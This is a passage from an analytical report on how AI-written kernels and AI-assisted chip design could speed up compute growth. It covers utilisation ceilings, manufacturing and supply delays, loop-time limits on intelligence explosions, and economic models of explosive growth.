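If a kernel accounts for 5% of a run's time, eliminating that time entirely would shorten the run by only 5%. To get large gains, AI has to improve many kernels, along with the communication between chips. Cheap AI labour helps because it can tune hundreds of minor kernels that no engineer would have had time for, which raises p in the table.

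### The utilisation ceiling

AI-written kernels can't raise utilisation above 100%. Suppose a company's chips run at 40% of their peak speed. With the training algorithm and number format fixed, perfect software could make them do at most 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 times as much work. The practical limit is lower, because chips sometimes wait for each other or break down. If the highest achievable utilisation is 80%, the company could at most double its output.

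The next table compares the maximum gain with recent trends. The third column uses chip price-performance growth of 49% a year. The fourth uses effective compute growth of 15× a year, the product of 5× from physical compute and 3× from software.

| Current utilisation | Maximum gain | Equivalent progress in chip price-performance | Equivalent growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3× | 3.0 years | 5 months |
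| 40% | 2.5× | 2.3 years | 4 months |
| 60% | 1.7× | 1.3 years | 2 months |
| 89% | 1.1× | 4 months | 2 weeks |

For a company at 40% utilization, perfect kernels would give a 2.5-fold gain, equal to more than two years of chip improvements. But because effective compute has been growing so fast, that gain would bring forward the capabilities of larger training runs by only about four months. If spending grew more slowly, the same gain would bring them forward by more.

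Part of this gain would have come anyway. If utilisation kept rising 1.1-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found, it would go from 40% to 100% in just under ten years. AI that achieved this in one year would bring forward the improvements of the following nine years. Growth in effective compute would jump for a year and then fall slightly below its old rate.

Running a model can involve a different ceiling, set by memory speed, because the chips must read the model's parameters to write each token for a single user. The pseudonymous chip analyst zartbot, in *重新设计推理芯片* (a title that means "redesigning inference chips"), sets out the limit that OpenAI uses:

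maximum tokens per second for one user = N × M ÷ K

The theoretical limit in tokens per second is the number of chips times the memory speed of each, divided by the size of the model. For 128 Jalapeño chips and a model of a trillion bytes, the limit is 128 × 15.4 trillion ÷ 1 trillion, or about 2,000 tokens per second. OpenAI acknowledges that its real system falls well short of this. By zartbot's estimate, systems built on Nvidia's recent chips reach only 100 to 200 tokens per second with a trillion-parameter model, about 10% of the theoretical speed.

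Closing that gap would mostly make answers faster. It would not provide ten times as much computing power, because operators already read the parameters once and use them for many users at the same time, so a system that is slow for each user can still have a high total output. Faster answers could still matter for AI research, since an agent that works through thousands of steps in sequence would finish sooner.

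### What raises the ceiling

The 2.5-fold limit assumes that number formats, algorithms and chips stay the same, but developers keep changing all of them. Halving the number of bits per value halves the demand on both memory and arithmetic (Modal, 2026). If the company at 40% utilisation switches to a format with twice the peak speed, and its kernels at first do no more operations per second, its utilisation drops to 20% and its possible gain doubles to fivefold. But the number of bits can be halved only a few more times. Attention is also harder to run at low precision, so models such as GPT-OSS keep it in a more precise format.

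New algorithms can get more useful output from the same memory traffic. Speculative decoding, the drafting method behind multi-token prediction, lets the chips read the large model's parameters less often. OpenAI estimates that this raises the maximum speed of its 128 chips from 1,000–2,000 tokens per second to 5,000–10,000. SemiAnalysis estimates that it cuts the cost per token by a factor of three to five.

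New chips reopen the gap between possible and actual performance because kernels written for older chips rarely suit them. Experts wrote FlashAttention-4 specifically for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and it was about 20% faster than the best earlier kernel, according to Frye, Wang and Feng (2025). AI could write such kernels sooner for each new chip, but that alone wouldn't make progress steadily faster.

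Suppose, for example, that new chips come out every two years, and engineers take a year to raise utilisation steadily from 30% to 60%. Average utilisation over the two years is then 52.5%. If AI does the same work in a month, the average rises to 59.4%, which gives 13% more computation from each generation. Because this gain is the same for every generation, the trend line moves up by 13% but keeps its slope. The slope changes only if AI also makes new formats, algorithms or chips arrive more often, or if the gain grows with each generation.

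### Moving AI software to other chips

How quickly kernels can be written also affects which chips a developer can use. Engineers have spent many years tuning software for Nvidia's chips, most of it in CUDA, the company's programming platform. A rival chip may have a high peak speed and still perform badly because nobody has written good kernels for it. *GPU Performance Portability Needs Autotuning* (Ringlein, Parnell and Stoica, 2025) argues that reliance on one dominant platform locks customers in and raises barriers for new AI hardware.

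Jalapeño had no existing software. Using Codex with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's team got three open models that were not part of its production plan running at high performance within two months. SemiAnalysis notes that Nvidia's Rubin had a one-month head start but only early results by August, and suggests that Nvidia's advantage from CUDA may be over.

That goes further than the evidence. OpenAI's engineers designed the chip for AI to program and knew it in detail, whereas a customer who buys a rival's chip has only the documentation and tools that come with it. The three models were older than the largest open models that Nvidia and AMD had published results for. Jalapeño also doesn't train models, so it provides little evidence about moving a large training run to new hardware. The low scores on Together AI's multi-chip benchmark suggest such a move would be harder.

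Engineers can also make software portable without AI. Triton is a programming language that lets them write a kernel without specifying every detail of the chip. In *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel*, Ringlein, van Lunteren and colleagues (2025) built an attention kernel using only Triton that runs efficiently on different makers' hardware. In earlier work, they had software try many settings and keep the fastest for each chip. Gluon, OpenAI's language for programming Jalapeño, is an extension of Triton, so the models had existing work to build on.

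If porting becomes easy, developers can buy whichever chips offer the most computation for their money, which would bring a one-off saving on Nvidia's profit margin. New chip designs would also be less risky, since a start-up would no longer need thousands of customers to write software for its product. But Nvidia can use the same AI tools to improve its own kernels, so its chips would get faster too. It would mainly lose the advantage of having more tuned software than anyone else.

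Cheap kernels also weaken the hardware lottery that Hooker described. Researchers who tried an unusual network design used to get a slow first version and could rarely afford an expert to speed it up. With METR's break-even point of 27 hours, custom kernels are now worthwhile even for a project that spends a few hundred dollars on computing. More designs can therefore be compared fairly with the Transformer, whose kernels experts have refined for years.

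Better kernels can't fix a physical mismatch between a model and a chip, though. A model design that rarely multiplies large matrices will leave most of a modern AI chip idle, however well AI writes its code. It would need a different chip, which would still have to be manufactured even if the software were ready in weeks. SemiAnalysis expects Jalapeño's remaining hurdles to be mostly in hardware, namely how many chips OpenAI can get produced and how well it can install and operate them.

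## How long a better design takes to become usable computing power

Unlike a faster kernel, a better circuit helps only after a factory has turned it into chips. For two recent AI chips, the first systems reach customers about 10 to 13 months after tape-out, and large numbers follow later. These delays limit how soon AI-assisted design can affect AI capabilities.

### From tape-out to a working system

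After tape-out, the factory makes masks, which are stencils for each layer of the chip. It then builds the circuits on a silicon wafer one layer at a time. For each layer, machines deposit a material, project the pattern onto it with light and etch away what isn't needed. Extra machines let a factory process more wafers at once, but they don't get the first wafer finished much sooner, because each layer has to go on top of the last.

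TSMC's accounts give a rough idea of how long chip production takes. In mid-2026 the company held inventory equal to 87 days of production, according to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). That figure includes raw materials and finished goods as well as wafers in process, so it isn't a direct measure of production time.

The factory produces bare silicon. Packaging then joins the dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies them with data. TSMC's main packaging method for AI chips is CoWoS. A Blackwell package, for example, holds two large dies and eight memory stacks.

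Every finished chip also needs testing, which takes longer with each generation. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* says a Blackwell chip takes three to four times as long to test as one from Nvidia's previous generation, and a Rubin chip could take up to seven times as long. A machine that tested 70 of the older chips a day might therefore test only ten Rubin chips.

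OpenAI received its first Jalapeño chips about six months after tape-out and planned to start deploying them about seven months later. Nvidia's Rubin was faster, with systems starting to reach customers in August 2026, about ten months after tape-out. Between the first chips and deployment, engineers look for faults, write kernels and test whole racks. If they find a fault that software can't work around, they have to revise the design and send it back to the factory, which can add up to six months.

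The first systems contribute little computing power. On SemiAnalysis's forecast, Jalapeño reaches large volumes only about two years after tape-out.

Data centres take longer to prepare, but that work can go on while engineers are still designing the chip. The summary in Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of TSMC's January 2026 earnings call, says that the main cloud companies had planned their power supply five to six years earlier. Chips that arrive nine months early are useful only if a powered building is ready for them or they can replace older chips in an existing one.

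### What limits supply in late 2026

Developers can't get as many AI chips as they want, and several inputs are scarce at once. The number of chips a company can produce in a month is the smallest of four quantities:

- dies available ÷ dies per chip
- packages the packaging lines can assemble
- memory stacks available ÷ stacks per chip
- hours of testing available ÷ hours per chip

Packaging is the limit TSMC has named most directly. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July that packaging capacity was tight enough to limit his customers' growth, and that he would welcome competitors taking some of the work. He also said testers were in short supply. In October he said CoWoS supply still fell short of demand despite large increases every year, according to the Taiwanese news site NOWnews.

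Estimates of packaging capacity differ. Tom's Hardware cites figures of more than 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* cites a Taiwanese newspaper's figures of more than 130,000 and 200,000. Capacity would grow 1.5-fold to 2.1-fold in a year on these figures. The number of chips would grow at a different rate, because newer packages are larger and fewer fit on a wafer.

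TSMC's 3-nanometre factories are also full. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports SemiAnalysis's estimate that their effective utilisation would pass 100% in the second half of 2026, as TSMC moved some production steps to other factories. SemiAnalysis expected the shortage to last at least two years. Weak demand for smartphones provides some relief. If TSMC moved a quarter of its 3-nanometre phone wafers to AI, it could produce about 700,000 more Rubin chips.

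The memory shortage may last longest. SK Hynix, which supplies high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to Nvidia, warned in October that the shortage could continue through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Customers have signed long-term agreements for more than half of the company's 2027 and 2028 capacity. Analysts expect supply to meet only about 60% of HBM demand by the end of 2027 (Maruccia, *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*). HBM needs about three times as much wafer capacity as standard memory, and the next generation could need nearly four times as much.

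Suppliers have an interest in describing their products as scarce, but their profits support the claim. In the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix's operating profit was 80% of its revenue, so buyers are evidently paying far more for memory than it costs to make. TSMC's operating profit that quarter was 58.7% of its revenue, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*. Wei says TSMC avoids sudden price rises that would hurt its customers, so its lower margin doesn't show that wafers are less scarce than memory.

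Power seems to be a smaller constraint for now. In January TSMC's managers named wafer supply, not electricity, as the main bottleneck for AI. The company later sent teams to the United States to check its customers' data centres and power supply, and Wei called the results positive. But Ganglani reports that investors are worried about delays in data-centre construction, and power could become the main limit if chip supply catches up.

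These shortages affect which design improvements are useful. Suppose a company can get enough dies for 130,000 chips a month, memory for 110,000 and packaging for 100,000. If AI makes each die 10% smaller, the company can get dies for about 144,000 chips, but it still produces only 100,000 because packaging is the limit. If it instead keeps the die the same size and fills the saved space with arithmetic circuits, each package can deliver more computing power. A design that does the same work with less memory would also help once packaging is no longer the limit.

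Finishing a design early also doesn't add manufacturing capacity, so a new chip that goes into production nine months early mostly uses wafers, packaging and memory that would have gone to older chips. Total computing power rises because each new chip does more with those inputs.

### New factories and new processes

Expanding supply takes years. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to bring up to full production. A factory approved in December 2026 would therefore reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031.

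The new capacity that will arrive sooner was planned earlier. TSMC has nearly 20 factories and packaging plants in development, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). It plans to start volume production at a new 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, at its second Arizona factory in the third quarter of 2027, and at its second factory in Japan in 2028. It is also converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips, which is quicker than building a new factory.

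Elon Musk's planned Terafab will test whether a newcomer can move faster. Musk announced the project in early 2026 and aims for a test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028. He acknowledges that the schedule is very uncertain, and Wei says there are no shortcuts.

A new manufacturing process takes even longer. TSMC estimates that it takes five to seven years to develop a process such as A14, build capacity for it and bring it to high volume. At that pace, a new process that AI thought of in late 2026 would reach high volume between late 2031 and late 2033. TSMC expects volume production of A14, its next process, in 2028. Compared with the current 2-nanometre process, A14 will fit close to 20% more transistors in the same area and run 10–15% faster at the same power.

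Even after production starts, a new manufacturing process spreads gradually. TSMC began volume production of 2-nanometre chips in late 2025, and they made up 3% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third.

Transistor density now improves slowly. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* gives a typical gain of 15–20% every three years, or about 5–6% a year, compared with 41% a year under Moore's law. TSMC is making up for this by putting more silicon in each package. It says a top package in 2029 could hold 48 times as many transistors for computing as one from 2024, with four times the transistor density and 24 dies instead of two. Each package would be more powerful but would use twelve times as much silicon, so adding dies doesn't relieve a shortage of wafers.

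### Which delays AI can shorten

The table brings together the main delays. The Jalapeño figures for deployment and volume production are plans or forecasts.

| Step | Time in late 2026 | Can AI design work shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Design, up to tape-out | 9 months for Jalapeño, traditionally 18 months or more | Yes |
| Making and packaging the first chips | About 6 months for Jalapeño | Very little |
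| Finding faults, writing software and testing systems | About 7 months for Jalapeño | Partly |
| Reaching large volumes | About another year for Jalapeño | Very little while capacity is scarce |
| Delivery of new factory equipment | Up to 8 months | No |
| Building a factory and reaching full output | 3–5 years | No |
| Developing a process and bringing it to high volume | 5–7 years | Partly |

If design takes 18 months and the first systems arrive 13 months after tape-out, the whole project takes 31 months. Saving nine months of design would make the project 1.4 times as fast. Instant design would make it only 2.4 times as fast, because the 13 months after tape-out would remain. HotHardware puts traditional design time at two to three years, counted from the first concept. With that design time, instant design would make the project 2.8 to 3.8 times as fast.

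AI can also save time after tape-out. Better verification reduces the risk of a fault that requires another manufacturing run, and avoiding one such run could save as much time as a large speed-up in writing RTL. AI-written kernels can also be ready sooner after the first chips arrive, as they were for Jalapeño.

For a new manufacturing process, AI could help engineers learn more from each batch of test wafers and so need fewer batches, but they would still have to wait for the factory to make each one. More capable AI might eventually invent faster ways to make chips or build factories. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) suggests that this could happen after software progress rapidly raises AI capabilities. But those inventions would first need new equipment and physical tests.

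### How much sooner capabilities arrive

Suppose AI-assisted design brings every future generation of chips forward by nine months. Chip price-performance has recently grown 1.49× a year, so the chips on sale at any date would offer 1.49^0.75 = 1.35 times as much computing power per dollar as they otherwise would. This is a one-off gain. If only one generation came early, the gain would disappear when the next arrived on its original date.

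Other sources of progress are growing too, so a nine-month lead in chips brings capabilities forward by less than nine months:

time gained = 9 months × ln(growth from better chips) ÷ ln(total growth)

Training compute has grown about 5× a year, so the time gained is 9 × ln 1.49 ÷ ln 5 = 2.2 months. If software also improves 3× a year, effective compute grows 15× a year and the time gained falls to 1.3 months. If software improves 10× a year, the time gained is less than a month.

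The result depends heavily on how fast spending grows. If budgets stopped growing, the nine-month lead would bring a given amount of training compute forward by the full nine months. With software improving 3× a year, it would bring a given amount of effective compute forward by 2.4 months.

A faster growth rate has a larger effect. Forethought reports interviews in which experts thought an AI chip designer that thinks 100 times as fast as people might raise FLOP per dollar 1.5- to 4-fold over the next year, making hardware progress two to four times as fast. Forethought calls its essay a rough research note, so these figures are best read as informed guesses.

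At the low end of that range, annual growth in price-performance would rise from 1.49× to 2.2× (1.49²), and annual growth in training compute would rise from 5× to about 7.5×. If the change took effect at once, a 1,000-fold rise in training compute would take 3.4 years instead of 4.3. With software improving 3× a year, a 1,000-fold rise in effective compute would take 2.2 years instead of 2.6.

However, the faster growth can't begin until the new designs reach data centres. The last column of the table assumes this takes 13 months, as planned for Jalapeño.

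| Software progress per year | Months to a 1,000-fold rise at current rates | If chips improve twice as fast from today | If they do so after 13 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 41 | 44 |
| 3× | 31 | 27 | 28 |
| 10× | 21 | 19 | 20 |

If software progresses 3× a year, the delay cuts the time saved from about four months to just over two. The time saved keeps growing for as long as the faster rate lasts, and for a million-fold rise it would be about six months, even with the delay.

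One-off gains could also be large if current designs are far from the best possible. The experts in Forethought's note thought a perfect graphics processor might offer 10 to 100 times as much FLOP per dollar. With effective compute growing 15× a year, a tenfold gain equals about ten months of progress and a hundredfold gain about 20 months. No published result from AI-assisted design comes close to a tenfold gain. OpenAI's savings in circuit area, for example, were about 10% for whole units.

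All these calculations treat new chips as the whole stock, but older chips stay in use. If installed computing power would grow by a factor of g each year without the new design, and no chips retire, purchases made after a given date would make up 1 − g^(−t) of that stock t years later. The next table applies this share to the case where every chip sold after that date has a new design that is 1.35 times as good for its price, using illustrative growth rates.

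| Time since the new chips went on sale | Share of stock, if it doubles each year | Gain in total computing power | Share of stock, if it triples each year | Gain in total computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16% | 6% | 24% | 8% |
| 6 months | 29% | 10% | 42% | 15% |
| 1 year | 50% | 18% | 67% | 23% |
| 2 years | 75% | 26% | 89% | 31% |

This matters more for running many AI researchers, which can use chips of any age, than for the largest training runs, because a developer can fill a new data centre with the newest chips and train its next model there.

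### Loop time and the limits of explosive growth

The loop time, which is how long one full turn of a feedback loop takes, partly determines how fast gains build up. Toby Ord calls this the generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and argues that it determines which kinds of explosive growth are possible.

Many models of AI feedback use an equation such as

rate of improvement in A = k × A^r

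where A is a measure of AI capability, and k and r are constants. If r is 1, A grows exponentially. If r is greater than 1, A grows faster and faster and reaches infinity on a particular date. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line, called a vertical asymptote. Researchers who use such models don't expect infinite capability. They expect the equation to fit for a while and then fail as progress meets some limit.

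Ord points out that this equation assumes instant feedback, so that every tiny improvement immediately speeds up the next. Real feedback takes time, because a better AI system has to do some research before a still better one can exist. He therefore describes progress in steps:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

Here Aₙ is capability after n turns of the loop, and f(Aₙ) is the gain from the next turn. If every turn takes a year, only ten turns can happen in ten years. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is finite after ten years, however large the gains are. The same holds if turns get shorter but always take at least some minimum time, such as a month or a second.

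Growth can still be extremely fast. Suppose capability starts at 2 and squares with each one-year cycle, reaching 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536. The doubling time falls from a year to six months, then three months, then six weeks. Growth never reaches a vertical asymptote, although the falling doubling times alone might suggest one.

An asymptote requires infinitely many turns of the loop to fit into a finite time, which is possible if the turns shorten quickly enough. If they take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they add up to two years. But the total grows without limit if they take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, even though these turns also shrink towards zero. Ord proves that growth has a vertical asymptote only if the loop times have a finite sum and the gains add up to infinity. The gains can stay the same size each turn if the turns shorten fast enough.

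He expects loop times to reach a minimum instead. In his account, growth would speed up while AI shortens the loop, settle into a faster exponential once the loop can't get any shorter, and level off as capability approaches a ceiling. The conclusion about asymptotes still holds if improvements arrive smoothly but with a delay.

### How short each loop can get

The main delay in the software loop is training a new leading model, which took about three months in early 2025, according to Forethought. Smaller changes are faster. Ord notes that an AI system can redesign its own scaffold, the program that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. But such changes affect only a small part of what makes a system capable, so repeating them soon stops helping. The same is true of AI-written kernels.

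Better software could make training runs shorter, unless developers use the savings to train larger models. Experiments would still take time to run, so each pass through the software loop would have a minimum length, though it could be far below three months.

The chip-technology loop has a much longer minimum time than the software loop. At Jalapeño's pace, design takes nine months, the first systems arrive 13 months later, and training a new model on them takes another three, for a total of 25 months. Even with instant design, the loop would take 16 months, during which the software loop could run five times at its current speed. Loops that involve a new manufacturing process take many years, and Ord estimates that replacing today's most advanced chip-printing technology would take decades.

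Companies can release chips more often than this because they work on several generations at once. OpenAI was close to taping out its second chip before it had deployed its first. But AI systems that run on the first chip can't contribute to a second design that is already finished. Feedback therefore depends more on the full loop time than on the gap between releases.

A 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which Ord describes, shows how much the minimum time per turn of the chip loop matters. In the model, AI does the research that keeps Moore's law going. When chips double in speed, the AI researchers do too, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and computing speed becomes infinite after four years. If every turn must take at least 16 months, the first doubling still takes 24 months and each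 later one takes 16, so chips are four times as fast after four years.

Solomonoff's model is too optimistic even with the minimum, because it also assumes that research never gets harder. More capable AI might, however, shorten the 16 months, for example by making fabrication faster. That would speed up growth, but it would produce an asymptote only if manufacturing time could keep falling towards zero.

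### Large gains without an asymptote

Ruling out an asymptote does little to establish how fast AI could improve in practice. The pace also depends heavily on the size of the gain from each turn. The table shows the growth per year if the same gain repeats.

| Gain from each turn | Software loop, 3 months | Chip-technology loop, 25 months | Chip-technology loop, 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 16× a year | 1.4× a year | 1.7× a year |
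| 4× | 256× a year | 1.9× a year | 2.8× a year |
| 10× | 10,000× a year | 3.0× a year | 5.6× a year |

A doubling every three months is close to the recent growth in effective compute, which includes growth in spending and better chips as well as better software. If a software loop delivered a fourfold gain each turn without any change in loop time, growth would be far faster than any on record. Even with instant design, the chip-technology loop would need a gain of nearly tenfold per turn to add growth of 5.6× a year, which is similar to the current growth in training compute from all sources.

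Ord warns against taking comfort from the lack of an asymptote. If AI made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would happen every year without changing the shape of the curve. Companies, researchers and governments would have far less time to notice and respond to new risks.

He also argues that measurements over a short period can't show whether growth is heading toward an asymptote. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would be faster than exponential, but capability would never become infinite if growth kept rising by ten percentage points a month. He suggests that governments could require leading AI developers to report their loop times, especially for the main stages of training.

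## Economic models in which software and chip research feed each other

When AI systems do the research that improves AI, each improvement supplies more research effort for the next. Progress accelerates only if this extra effort grows faster than the research gets harder. Economists have modelled this feedback for chips, for software and for both together. In the joint models, automating a small part of chip research has a large effect.

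### One technology that improves itself

Bloom and colleagues described research with the equation growth rate of A = α × S × A^(−β), where A is the level of a technology, S is research effort and β measures diminishing returns. Suppose AI takes over all the research, and a technology that is twice as good supplies twice as much of it. S is then proportional to A, so for some constant k:

growth rate of A = k × A^(1−β)

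When A doubles, AI supplies twice the effort, but the next percentage gain takes 2^β times as much effort as before. If β is above 1, the difficulty grows faster than the effort and progress slows. If β equals 1, the two cancel and growth is exponential. If β is below 1, the result is what economists call explosive growth, in which growth keeps speeding up and A reaches infinity in the equation after 1 ÷ ((1 − β) × initial growth rate) years.

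The table shows what happens if A starts at a growth rate that would double it in a year.

| β | Growth rate after A has doubled, relative to the start | Type of growth | Years until the equation reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.74 | Explosive | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | Explosive | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | Explosive | 14 |
| 1 | 1 | Exponential | Never |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | Slowing | Never |
| 3.1 | 0.23 | Slowing | Never |

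Many researchers quote the return to research, 1/β, instead of β. The return is the number of times a technology doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. If β is 0.2, the return is 5. Growth is explosive if the return is above 1.

### Early models of AI labour and Moore's law

The first models of this kind were about chips. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from a world in which human computer scientists doubled the computing power per dollar every four years. He then let money buy artificial computer scientists:

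- yearly increase in the research community = spending × computing power per dollar
- growth rate of computing power per dollar = 0.173 × size of the research community

The human community has size 1, and 0.173 is the rate that gives a doubling every four years. Solomonoff measured spending so that a value of 1 would buy, in one year at the original prices, as many artificial researchers as there were human ones. Computing power becomes infinite after 4.6 years with spending of 1, after 11.1 years with 0.1, and after 21.5 years with 0.01. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because falling computer prices offset most of the cut.

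These results depend on costs continuing to fall exponentially. Solomonoff wrote that costs had fallen this way only because engineers kept finding new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He didn't take the infinity literally, but he thought the research community could grow at least a hundredfold in about 11 years.

In Solomonoff's equations, research never gets harder, which amounts to a β of zero. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, by the roboticist Moravec (1999), starts with the same assumption and then weakens it. In his first model, computers add to the world's knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, and their speed rises exponentially with knowledge. He considered this too optimistic, because much new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete instead of adding to it. Speed still became infinite when it rose with the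 square of knowledge (a β of 0.5), but it grew only exponentially when it was proportional to knowledge (a β of 1).

Four years later, Moravec (2003) solved the general case in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. If the yearly gain in x is x raised to some power, x reaches infinity in a finite time for any power above 1. This takes ten times as long with a power of 1.1 as with a power of 2.

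Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found that mainstream economists usually chose growth equations that ruled out explosive growth, which they considered unrealistic. In one model he reviewed, innovation depends on existing technology and the capital spent on research. Suppose a 1% increase in either raises the rate of innovation by 0.6%. Neither effect alone would cause explosive growth, but the two together would, because 0.6 + 0.6 is more than 1.

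### Two technologies that help each other

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an innovation network, in which progress in one research field makes the others more productive. Chip and software research can feed each other in this way.

A simple case shows how such spillovers offset diminishing returns. Suppose AI does all the research on both software and chips. The AI labour that a fixed number of chips can supply is proportional to chip speed times software efficiency. Let β be 1.5 for each technology, so that neither could keep accelerating alone.

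If only software doubles, AI labour doubles, but the next percentage gain in software takes 2^1.5 = 2.83 times the effort, so software progress slows to 0.71 times its former rate. If software and chips both double, AI labour quadruples while research in each field gets only 2.83 times harder, so both technologies improve 1.41 times as fast as before and growth is explosive.

Chips would speed up software research even if people did all the chip design. If β is 1 for software and AI does all software research, each doubling of computing power would double the growth rate of software. This holds only if research effort grows in step with AI labour, which it would not if experiments were a strong bottleneck, as in one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

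### The explosion condition

In practice AI does only some of the research, and it also affects the economy that pays for chips. Davidson and colleagues' model therefore has a technological feedback loop, which runs through research, and an economic one, in which higher output finances further research. For software (S), hardware (H), general research on all other technology (G) and the production of goods and services (Y), a simple form of the explosion condition is:

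f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_G/β_G + f_Y > 1

Each f is the share of an area's tasks that AI has automated. If AI labour grows by 1%, research effort in an area grows by f%, because people still do the other tasks. As with Moore's law, effort that grows by f% a year can sustain growth of f/β% a year in the technology. Better software and hardware directly increase AI labour. General research and automated production raise output, so more can be spent on chips. If 1% more AI labour leads to more than 1% of further growth in AI labour, growth is explosive.

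Davidson and colleagues use a β of about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for the economy as a whole. The hardware value comes from Bloom and colleagues' data on Moore's law. An automated task in each area has a weight of 1/β.

| Area | β | Weight of the automated share |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1 | 1 |
| Hardware research | 0.2 | 5 |
| General research | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| Goods and services | – | 1 |

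If AI automates the same share f in several areas, the threshold is 1 divided by the sum of their weights.

| What AI automates | Sum of the weights | Share needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software research only | 1 | Even 100% gives only exponential growth |
| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 | 17% |
| All four areas | 7.3 | 13% |

(With these rounded values the last threshold comes to just under 14%. The paper's figure is 13%.)

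Automating a share of chip research counts five times as much as automating an equal share of software research, because returns diminish more slowly in chip research. Doubling total research on chips has historically led to about five doublings of the technology, whereas doubling research on software leads to about one. This compares shares of each field's tasks, so it doesn't mean that an hour of AI work is worth five times as much on a chip as on a training algorithm.

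### The six-year simulation

Davidson and colleagues also simulated a case, calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in the other sectors. In this simulation, growth reaches a singularity, the point at which the equations give infinity, within six years.

The condition makes it possible to see which sectors matter in this case:

1.00 (software) + 0.25 (hardware) + 0.02 (general research) + 0.05 (goods and services) = 1.32

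Fully automating software research brings growth only to the borderline between exponential and explosive. Automation in the other sectors adds the 0.32 above that borderline, and hardware accounts for almost four-fifths of this addition. Automating 5% of chip-research tasks adds more than all the automation outside AI research.

### Dates, delays and the value for hardware

The condition determines only whether growth eventually becomes explosive. A sum of 1.01 satisfies it, but with such a small margin, the effect could take many decades to become visible. The six-year date comes from the simulation's other assumptions, including how fast each technology is improving at the start.

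It also depends on feedback without long delays. At Jalapeño's pace, a full turn of the chip-technology loop takes about 25 months, so fewer than three turns fit into six years. This delay matters because most of the simulation's margin above the borderline comes from hardware, which has the longest wait of any part of AI research. Ord's proof shows that a minimum loop time would rule out a singularity, although growth could still become very fast.

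The thresholds are also sensitive to the β for hardware. The value of 0.2 comes from data that end in 2014. For most of the period they cover, physical limits were distant, and testing a new design or process in a factory cost far less than it does now. The value would be 0.4 if research inputs actually grew twice as fast as measured, and 0.34 if density now grows at only 20% a year. The next table applies the simple condition to these values and to a β of 1, which would put hardware on a par with software.

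| β for hardware | Threshold, hardware research only | Threshold, software and hardware research | Sum in the six-year case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 17% | 1.32 |
| 0.34 | 34% | 25% | 1.21 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 29% | 1.19 |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 1.12 |

The six-year case stays above the borderline in every row because it assumes that AI has already automated all software research. It is more sensitive to the β for software. If that β were 1.5 instead of 1, the sum would fall to 0.98 even with the original β for hardware.

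The history of chip design is another test, which the condition seems to fail. By the 1990s, design software surely did more than 20% of the tasks that engineers had done by hand in 1971. If β is 0.2, transistor counts should then have grown explosively, but they kept doubling every two years.

A likely explanation is that the remaining human work came to limit progress. In the condition, an automated share of 20% means that each extra 1% of AI labour adds 0.2% to research effort, however much AI labour there already is. Past automation apparently didn't have such a lasting effect.

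### Tasks that only people can do

Economists model such bottlenecks by treating tasks as complements, so that plenty of one can't fully make up for a lack of another. Davidson and colleagues conclude that their result still holds with bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The share of tasks that AI can do has to keep growing, whereas the simpler condition requires only a fixed share.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out what "fast enough" means for software research. The model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, written α. Efficiency is the amount of research that one unit of computing power does on those tasks. If L is the number of human researchers and AI labour is unlimited, research effort can't exceed

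L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. Tadepalli's central value for σ is 0.61. The next table uses it to show total research effort, with the human researchers working alone counted as 1.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Effort if AI labour is 100 times human labour | Effort if AI labour is 10,000 times human labour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 | 5.9 |
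| 90% | 68 | 315 |
| 99% | 101 | 7,800 |

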